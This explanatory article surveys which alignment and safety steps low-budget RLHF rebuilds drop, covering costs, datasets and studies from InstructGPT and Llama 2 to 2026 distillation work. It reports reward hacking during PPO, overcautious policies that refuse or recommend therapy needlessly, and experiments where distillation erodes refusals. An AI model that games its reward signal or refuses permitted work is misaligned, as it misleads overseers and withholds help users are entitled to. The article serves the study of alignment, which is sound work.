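# Which alignment steps are dropped when RLHF is rebuilt on a small budget

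## What a full RLHF pipeline contains and what each step costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used RLHF in 2022 and 2023 to turn raw language models into assistants that follow instructions and decline some harmful requests. Universities, non-profits, start-ups and open-source volunteers have since rebuilt it for a tiny fraction of the original cost, mostly by leaving steps out or replacing them with cheaper ones. The effect on safety depends on what the missing or replaced steps were for.

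### Why a pretrained model needs more training

Developers begin by pretraining a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model continues text fluently, but it may continue a request instead of answering it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more story assignments, presumably because on the web one assignment often follows another.

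The same researchers built InstructGPT by applying RLHF to GPT-3, and InstructGPT wrote the story. Their hired raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

The industrial pipelines behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2-Chat are useful standards for judging cheaper work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's pipeline, which added a separate collection of data about harm. Meta released Llama 2-Chat a year later as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's safety work in unusual detail.

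### From example answers to reinforcement learning

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which hired writers answer prompts as a good assistant would and the developer trains the model to reproduce their answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, some from its customers and some from the writers. It screened its roughly 40 contractors on how well they could spot harmful output and respond to sensitive prompts. Meta set aside millions of third-party examples and got better results from a smaller, cleaner set of its own. It stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. When it checked 180 human answers against the fine-tuned model's, the model's were often about as good, so it moved its annotation effort to comparing model answers.

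Anthropic skipped the demonstrations that the other two companies paid for. It started instead from a model trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless dialogues.

The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. When it checked, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

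Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. The team spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter their labels, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Many small teams reuse the public release of this dataset, which outside researchers have since audited. Meta bought by far the most comparisons, 1,418,091 in weekly batches, each with a grade for how much better the chosen answer was.

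A reward model turns these choices into a score. Developers build it from a copy of a language model, swapping the last layer, which predicts tokens, for one that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with chosen answer a and rejected answer b, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In words, the gap between the two scores stands for the probability that a person would choose a, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual choice a low probability. Equal scores mean a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13. If it trails by two points, they are 12% and 2.13. Training nudges the scores until the chosen answers tend to lead.

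Noise in the labels carries over to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted the choices of labelers in its training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model under training) writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage requires no human labeling, but the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and optimizing a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the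 model used for training scored the policy higher than the other model did, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost that keeps the policy's output probabilities close to those of a fixed earlier model. Training then maximizes the average, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

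Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability the earlier model (normally the SFT model) gives to it, and β is a number the developer picks. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the earlier model. As Lambert explains in *Training Overview*, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one lets it move further to increase reward.

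Developers disagree about how much the penalty matters. Touvron and colleagues found that it stabilized training and limited reward hacking, in which the reward model scores responses highly but people do not. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be wholly unnecessary. OpenAI added a term that mixes pretraining text into the updates, because RLHF alone had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests.

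Meta also used something simpler for most of the project. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes on that answer as if it were a demonstration. Meta did this only with its 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on the large model's answers. Training on another model's outputs is distillation, so that shortcut too has an industrial precedent. (None of the three pipelines used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on the pairs with no separate reward model.)

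A full pipeline repeats the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model and policy. As the policy improves, its answers resemble the reward model's training data less, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. Anthropic retrained both models roughly every week for about five weeks, each time gathering new comparisons from the latest policies. Meta trained five successive versions. To test whether repetition helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on the same number spread across three rounds, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A public dataset of old comparisons cannot provide this benefit, because its answers come from someone else's model.

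### The parts that exist only for safety

The steps described so far do not specifically address misuse, and InstructGPT's pipeline contained little beyond them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. As a result, the model followed users' instructions in most cases even when they were harmful, which the paper calls perhaps its greatest limitation. When instructed to be as biased as possible, the model produced more toxic text than plain GPT-3 of the same size. A small team that copies the InstructGPT recipe faithfully therefore has no harmlessness stage to drop.

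Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons side by side. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better answer. For the other kind, called red-teaming, they deliberately tried to draw harmful replies from the model and marked the more harmful of each pair. Red-teaming produced about 44,000 of the 160,000 comparisons. A reward model that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained mostly on helpfulness data tends to score the more harmful answer higher. Training on the mixture fixed this. The policies showed the same pattern, and crowdworkers could draw harmful replies far more easily from those trained only for helpfulness.

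Meta's safety work had more parts:

- Annotators wrote adversarial prompts together with safe answers to them, and these went into SFT. A few thousand were enough before the team switched to comparisons.
- Other annotators wrote prompts to provoke unsafe behavior and picked the safest of several replies. These comparisons trained a safety reward model, separate from the one for helpfulness.
- In safety context distillation, the model answered adversarial prompts with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and then trained on those answers without the instruction. Meta kept an answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.
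- More than 350 people, among them specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, red-teamed successive versions, and their findings went back into training.

During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low.

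Touvron and colleagues also measured the effect of the safety data. They held about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model, varying the safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose steeply and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta's own reward models did the scoring, which weakens the result somewhat. Still, it suggests that a team tracking only helpfulness would see no change after dropping the safety data.

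Over several rounds of human red-teaming on the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate at which testers found prompts that triggered a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Red-teaming takes time as well as money. Meta trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held back its release because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently.

### How developers measure safety

The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that give real help with the harm. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts, often worded adversarially, that a model complies with. Researchers tend to use the unsafe rate for plain requests and the attack success rate for deliberate attempts to get around a model's training.

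To measure safety carefully, Meta wrote about 2,000 adversarial prompts, roughly a third of which were multi-turn conversations. Three raters graded each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or 2. The raters agreed closely, but the results still depended on Meta's prompts and its definition of a violation, which covered financial advice without a disclaimer as well as help with crime. Touvron and colleagues warn that these standards probably favored their own model. Unsafe rates from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

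A model that replies "I can't answer that" to everything has an unsafe rate and an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, reveals this problem because such a model refuses all of them. Meta tested Llama 2-Chat for over-refusal with ordinary prompts and with 210 borderline ones that only sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. When trained on all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts and a much larger share of the borderline ones. Both rates rose with the amount of safety data.

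In real training runs, models do become overcautious. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who voiced the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected data. A flat refusal scores very well on a red-team prompt and is easy to learn. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful answer each time, so the dataset contained many examples of what to avoid but rarely showed what a thoughtful reply would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

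A weak model can also look safe. In Meta's comparison, the open model Falcon and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat both broke the safety rules on roughly 4% of prompts. But Falcon's answers were typically a sentence or two long and not very helpful, and it did much worse in multi-turn conversations. Similarly, OpenAI's SFT-only model got the best toxicity ratings of all its models, but raters liked it least, possibly because its answers were very short or broken. This matters for cheap rebuilds, which often start from small models. A low rate of unsafe answers is evidence of safety training only when it is reported with figures for over-refusal and ordinary helpfulness.

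Human grading is expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Meta used GPT-4 for a second opinion, randomly swapping the order of the answers because a judge may favor a position. Llama 2-Chat did less well against ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's own reward models were, which is a reason to distrust any developer that grades itself. But GPT-4's judgments were imprecise too. On Meta's safety comparisons, it picked the same answer as the human annotator 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test was difficult because many pairs were nearly tied and the prompt asked only for the "best" answer. Even Meta's specialized safety reward model scored only 64.5% overall, though it reached 94% where annotators had marked a clear difference. Judges have improved since 2023, but their grades are still most credible when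 someone has checked a sample against human grades.

### Where the money goes

At first, RLHF took little computing power compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report using 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the SFT of their largest model and 60 for its reinforcement learning. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day.) Together, the two steps used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to pretrain GPT-3.

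Memory is the harder constraint for a small team. PPO uses four models at once: the policy, the fixed earlier model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. SFT needs only one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so four of that size take 56, and training the policy and value model requires much more on top of that. OpenAI saved memory by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model with its 175-billion-parameter policy. Meta needed more memory because it added a second reward model for safety. Spreading Meta's large model across many processors also slowed answer generation about twentyfold. Its engineers found a workaround, but a team without such engineers has a good reason to skip the whole PPO stage.

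Labels cost far more than the early training runs, and replacing human labelers with an AI model saves more than any other single substitution. Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, a newsletter article by a researcher on open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), puts a human preference label at $5 to $20 and an AI model's judgment at less than one cent. At those prices, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million with human labelers and less than $15,000 with a model.

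Buying data from people involves overheads beyond the unit price. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one. The buyer has to write detailed instructions, expect to discard much of the early data, and have training and testing ready before the first batch arrives, or the data goes stale. Vendors put large customers first, and some have delivered what they owed only under threat of legal or financial action. Many new teams therefore use AI labels or somebody else's reward model from the start.

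Interconnects estimated in early 2025 that post-training (everything after pretraining) cost $10 million to $20 million in total for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 (2024), which had a post-training team of about 200 people. These are guesses based mainly on headcount and data bills, and the author thinks the Llama 3.1 figure could be much higher. Computing is also no longer a small expense, since post-training can take 40% or more of the total computing for reasoning models like OpenAI's o1.

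How spending on labels compares with spending on computing depends on which computing is counted. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the industry spent 3.1 times as much on human data as on computing in 2024. They compare the revenue of labeling companies with the cost of the final training runs of six leading models, which leaves out the experiments that came before. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at about 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. If OpenAI's ratio held across the industry, the same labeling bill would be about a third of spending on research computing.

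Much of the newer spending goes to reinforcement-learning tasks with automatic graders rather than to preference data. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry, report that laboratories mostly pay $200 to $2,000 per task, under contracts that often reach six or seven figures a quarter. These tasks train models in coding, office work and mathematics, so their prices show how far a small team is from the frontier in general but little about what anyone spends on making models harmless.

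A small budget, by these standards, runs from a few hundred dollars to a few million. Tülu 3, Ai2's openly documented pipeline, is near the top. Interconnects puts its cost at over $1 million, even though Ai2 bought no human data for it. SkyRL-SQL, a model for writing database queries, is at the bottom, with $360 of computing. Published prices like this usually cover only the last run. Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 annotated examples behind SkyRL-SQL cost about $60,000 to produce. Rebuilding a pipeline also costs much less than developing a new one, in large part because a team that follows a published recipe benefits from experiments another organization paid for.

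The table lists what a rebuild can leave out and still end up with a model that answers questions.

| Step a cheap rebuild can drop | Only for safety? | Scale in the industrial pipelines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written demonstrations | No | 13,000 prompts (InstructGPT); 27,540 examples (Llama 2-Chat); none at Anthropic | Writers |
| Human preference pairs | No | Rankings for 33,000 prompts (InstructGPT); about 160,000 pairs (Anthropic); 1.4 million (Llama 2-Chat) | $5 to $20 a label |
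| Screening of labelers, checks on data | Partly | Entry test for about 40 people (InstructGPT); spot checks of writing (Anthropic) | Staff time |
| Reward model | No | One (InstructGPT, Anthropic); two (Llama 2-Chat) | Memory, preference data |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | No | All three | Memory, engineers |
| Repeated rounds with new comparisons | No | Weekly for about five weeks (Anthropic); five versions (Llama 2-Chat) | New labels each round |
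| Red-team prompts and safety comparisons | Yes | About 44,000 pairs (Anthropic); part of the 1.4 million (Llama 2-Chat) | Labels |
| Separate safety reward model | Yes | Llama 2-Chat | Memory, safety labels |
| Safety context distillation | Yes | Llama 2-Chat | Some computing |
| Red-teaming by specialists | Yes | More than 350 people (Llama 2-Chat) | Specialists, delay |
| Human-graded safety test | Yes | About 2,000 prompts, three raters each (Llama 2-Chat) | Raters |
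| Over-refusal test | Yes | 210 borderline prompts (Llama 2-Chat) | Writing the prompts |

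## Spring 2023: copying a chatbot's answers and skipping preference training

The first cheap rebuilds kept only one step of the pipeline, supervised fine-tuning. In February 2023 Meta gave academic researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Within weeks, small teams had turned LLaMA into chatbots by fine-tuning it on answers from OpenAI's models. They collected no preference pairs, trained no reward model and ran no reinforcement learning. One reason was that open resources for RLHF were still rare. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared a dozen public training datasets using only supervised fine-tuning for this reason.

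### Alpaca, Vicuna and Dolly

In March 2023, a Stanford group announced *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started with 175 instructions with human-written answers, showed these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, so copying its answers gave Alpaca some of the results of preference training indirectly.

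Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. The prompts were everyday tasks such as writing emails, so the result provides little evidence about safety.

Taori and colleagues wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and restricted Alpaca to academic research. They listed toxicity, stereotypes and false statements among its faults. Their public demo used OpenAI's moderation service to filter out harmful content and a watermark to help others detect Alpaca's text. They took the demo down on March 21, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The data and recipe stayed public, and the group had acknowledged that anyone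 who trained their own model could avoid both the filter and the watermark.

Vicuna followed on March 30. Its makers, a team from several universities, gathered about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the training cost as about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion one. The data added nothing to those figures because users had produced it for free.

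To test the larger version, the team had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, in what the team called a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". The team also said it had not optimized Vicuna enough to guarantee safety or reduce toxicity and bias. The demo used OpenAI's moderation service to screen user input, but the team also released the 13-billion-parameter weights, which did not include this filter.

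The software company Databricks first copied Alpaca's method. Its *Hello Dolly*, published in March 2023, describes getting similar behavior from a much older open model, and Databricks later said training cost less than $30. Customers wanted to know whether they could use the model commercially. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that they could not, because Alpaca's data came from OpenAI, whose terms forbade using it to build a competitor.

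Databricks therefore held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write new examples, such as answers to open questions and summaries of Wikipedia passages. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," Ghodsi said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The staff wrote about 15,000 examples, slightly more than InstructGPT's SFT had used, and Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 only on these. Databricks had restored human-written demonstrations for legal reasons, but it still left out preference training.

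Copying also seemed to give better results, so a team that wanted an impressive chatbot had little reason to pay writers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with text-davinci-003's. The model trained on Dolly's data won 13.7% of the time, the one trained on Alpaca's 21.9%, and the one trained on ShareGPT conversations 70.5%. Length explains part of the gap, because ShareGPT answers were on average about four times as long as Dolly's and GPT-4 tended to favor long, varied answers. The Dolly-trained model did better than the Alpaca-trained one on school mathematics problems, scoring 18% to its 9.5%.

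### LIMA and the case for stopping at SFT

The best argument that preference training was unnecessary came in May 2023 from researchers at Meta and three universities. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

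*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Of these, 750 came from online forums and how-to articles, selected for quality and variety. The researchers wrote another 200 in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

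Smaller experiments supported the idea that quality and variety matter more than quantity. With 7-billion-parameter models, filtering forum answers for quality raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while using 16 times as many examples made no clear difference. Adding just 30 multi-turn dialogues to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

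These results are good evidence that a strong pretrained model needs few examples to become a useful assistant, but weaker evidence against preference training. LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different pretrained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, and Zhou and colleagues did not train a version of LIMA with preference data. They also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

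There is even less evidence on safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples contained a toxic or malicious request, each with a carefully written answer that refused all or part of it and explained why. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of the answers safe. LIMA's answers were safe for six of the ten prompts that had malicious intent. With only ten such prompts, the true rate of safe answers to malicious prompts could plausibly be from about 30% to more than 80%.

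LIMA was more likely to answer unsafely when the harmful intent was only implied. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when one user complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural, LIMA suggested a drug and explained how to give it.

That pattern shows a limit of the hypothesis. Thirteen examples may be enough to teach a model the style of a refusal, but the model also has to judge which requests to refuse, including requests unlike any in its training data. Llama 2-Chat used a few thousand safety examples in SFT alone.

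### What raters missed

Also in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested how much a model gains from imitating another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a public research dataset and from Discord chat servers. They varied the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens to see whether more of it brought the models closer to ChatGPT.

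About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better. The researchers say the quality surprised them at first.

On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies did no better than the plain LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% after. ChatGPT scored 31%. Training LLaMA instead on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers of the same type raised its score to 27%, so copying worked well for a narrow skill that the data covered.

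The raters had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy's explanation of two machine-learning algorithms had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues tested many more datasets and also found that ratings by people and by GPT-4 did not reflect differences in ability that benchmarks revealed. A team that relied on such ratings in 2023 could easily have believed it had reproduced ChatGPT.

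The copies did become less toxic. Gudibande and colleagues gave them the openings of texts that tend to lead to toxic continuations, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Copies trained on more ChatGPT answers produced less toxic output, as they learned to decline the way ChatGPT did. The researchers concluded that imitation can spare a developer the cost of annotating data if the pretrained model is strong enough. But the test measured only offensive language, so a model could score well on it while giving polite, detailed help with a crime.

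### How refusals get into a copy, and how they drop out

The way SFT works explains both the improvement and its limits. For each example, the training loss is

loss = −Σ log p( tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁ )

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each one. Training makes the teacher's answer more likely after that prompt and after similar prompts. If someone asked ChatGPT for a phishing email and it declined, the student learns to decline such requests. If it wrote the email, the student learns to write it. The formula contains no term for harm and no rejected answer to move away from.

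A student that starts from a raw pretrained model therefore learns to refuse mostly from the refusals in its training data. That data may contain few refusals if a team asks the teacher only for everyday tasks, which give it nothing to refuse. A team may also delete refusals because they make a chatbot seem unhelpful, as the Zephyr team did later in 2023 when it filtered its teacher's answers. Even a well-meant filter can remove them. The Vicuna team filtered out some "inappropriate" conversations, which may have included harmful requests that ChatGPT had turned down. Adding a few hundred safety examples to Alpaca-style data later proved an effective fix.

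### What experiments in 2026 changed

By 2026, small teams often started from a model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests, then distilled a larger model into it to improve its skills. Carelessly chosen distillation data can undo that refusal training.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with Databricks' old staff-written dataset, which is harmless. They paired each of several small safety-trained models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with a larger safety-trained teacher from the same family. Half of the training loss came from reproducing the human answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities for each token.

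On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 12% to 40% for the Llama student, from 18% to 31% for Qwen and from 12% to 20% for Gemma. Training the same students on the human answers alone gave rates of 23% for Llama, 32% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma. The safe teacher thus gave no consistent protection, as one would expect if none of the prompts in the data called for a refusal.

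Those figures are for training with the usual chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Training without the markers kept Qwen's rate at 18% and held Gemma's to 14%, but Llama's still reached 30%, and all three students were less useful than when trained with them.

Other experiments show that a teacher model can pass on a disposition that nobody can see in the text, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats.

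König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, applied the idea to safety. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by varying amounts, then used these models as teachers, fine-tuning fresh copies of the originals on their answers to harmless prompts. When the teacher's refusals were weakened most, the Qwen student complied with 60% of harmful test prompts, compared with 6% for a student trained on the unweakened model's answers. For Llama 2 the figures were 33% and 2%, and little transferred until the teacher's refusals were heavily weakened. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

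*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. König and colleagues used a version of LoRA, so their result may not carry over to full fine-tuning. That is little reassurance for small teams, because LoRA is attractive when money is short.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a disposition can also pass between model families. They trained two versions of a Qwen model as teachers, one inclined to risk harming people to reach a goal and the other inclined to avoid that risk. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. These answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The researchers trained students from three other model lines on them, then gave the students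 management scenarios in which meeting a target would put people at risk. One student, IBM's Granite, avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28% after learning from the other. An older Qwen student showed a similar gap, 59% versus 31%.

The effect remained after a third model reworded the answers. It was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model and almost absent when Granite was the student.

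This result only appears to contradict the idea that a copy inherits just what is in its data. When Tang and Yen tested their student models on direct harmful requests, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference. The science answers passed on a general attitude to risk, but they did not reliably pass on the habit of refusing.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also supports this. Its teacher models refused almost every time a particular trigger appeared in a prompt, but student models trained on their text picked up little of this behavior. Students trained on the teachers' full output probabilities could pick up much more. Refusing harmful requests is also a conditional behavior, which may be why it seems to need its own examples. Alignment is similarly uneven in distilled reasoning models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that they protect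 private information better but often refuse harmless requests.

Supplying those examples does not guarantee a safer student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three small safety-trained models safer by training them on about 28,000 adversarial prompts in several languages, each paired with a refusal from OpenAI's o1-mini, but the students became less safe. The 2023 account of inheritance therefore fits students that start with no refusals better than students that already have them.

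Tang and Yen's last experiment tested preference training, the step that the 2023 teams skipped. They gave each of four distilled students either more SFT, on a public safety dataset, or DPO on matching prompts. SFT raised compliance with HarmBench requests from 7–21% to 60–65%, while DPO lowered it to 7% or less. The SFT also cut the students' scores on science questions by 13 to 27 percentage points, so the data or settings may have been a poor choice, and the comparison probably overstates DPO's advantage. DPO did not remove all of the teacher's influence. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original Qwen model, by 13 points in one case and 7 in the other.

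## Reusing public human preference data without checking it

A team restoring preference training to a cheap pipeline needed preference pairs, and in 2023 the easiest way to get them was to download an existing dataset. Anthropic had published the comparisons behind its 2022 assistant as the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. HH was free and covered harm as well as helpfulness, while 160,000 new comparisons at $5 to $20 a label would have cost $800,000 to $3.2 million. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of HH, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 200 models trained on the dataset.

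Anyone who reused HH also relied on Anthropic's choice of labelers, its instructions to them and its checks on their work.

### What the original teams checked

Anthropic deliberately screened its labelers less than OpenAI did. Bai and colleagues invited experienced US workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, because spot checks had found worse data from a wider pool. They then read the dialogues of the most prolific workers and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

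The instructions were also brief. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference. Still, workers often preferred answers with broken web links, and the researchers called their own agreement with the workers poor compared with similar projects.

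Anthropic could still catch problems later because its crowdworkers kept comparing new versions of the model. Someone who downloaded the dataset got the labels without that feedback. Bai and colleagues also advised others training harmless models to collect different data, by having workers mainly pick the better reply instead of the more harmful one.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

The other free option was to recruit volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers produced most of a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, several others wrote alternative replies as the assistant, and others continued from each reply, so each conversation formed a tree. Volunteers also ranked the replies to each message, and software merged their rankings into a single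 order. Of the 66,497 trees, 10,968 were complete. Most of the rest were prompts that nobody had answered yet.

The project's detailed written guidelines explained each label and called for assistant replies that were polite, concise and alert to safety. Volunteers were to warn users about dangerous activities and refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content.

Quality control relied on the volunteers. They earned points for their work, and many of those points depended on how others later rated it. The system automatically removed messages that received several spam flags. Moderators reviewed reported messages and decided whose work to read first using a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the complaints against them.

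Kilcher and colleagues checked the moderation by running an automatic toxicity detector on about 75,000 messages. Deleted messages scored higher than retained ones in all six categories. The average obscenity score, for example, was 1.97% for deleted messages and 0.57% for the rest. But even the deleted messages scored low on average, so the detector alone would have missed much of what people removed. Some of those messages were probably inaccurate or badly written rather than toxic.

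Unpaid volunteers are not a cross-section of users. Of the 270 contributors who answered the project's survey, 89.1% were male, and their median age was 26. A few enthusiasts also supplied a large share of the data. Later projects recruited more deliberately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples: PRISM, which hired workers from underrepresented countries, and the Community Alignment dataset, for which Meta recruited 15,000 participants in five countries through the polling company YouGov.

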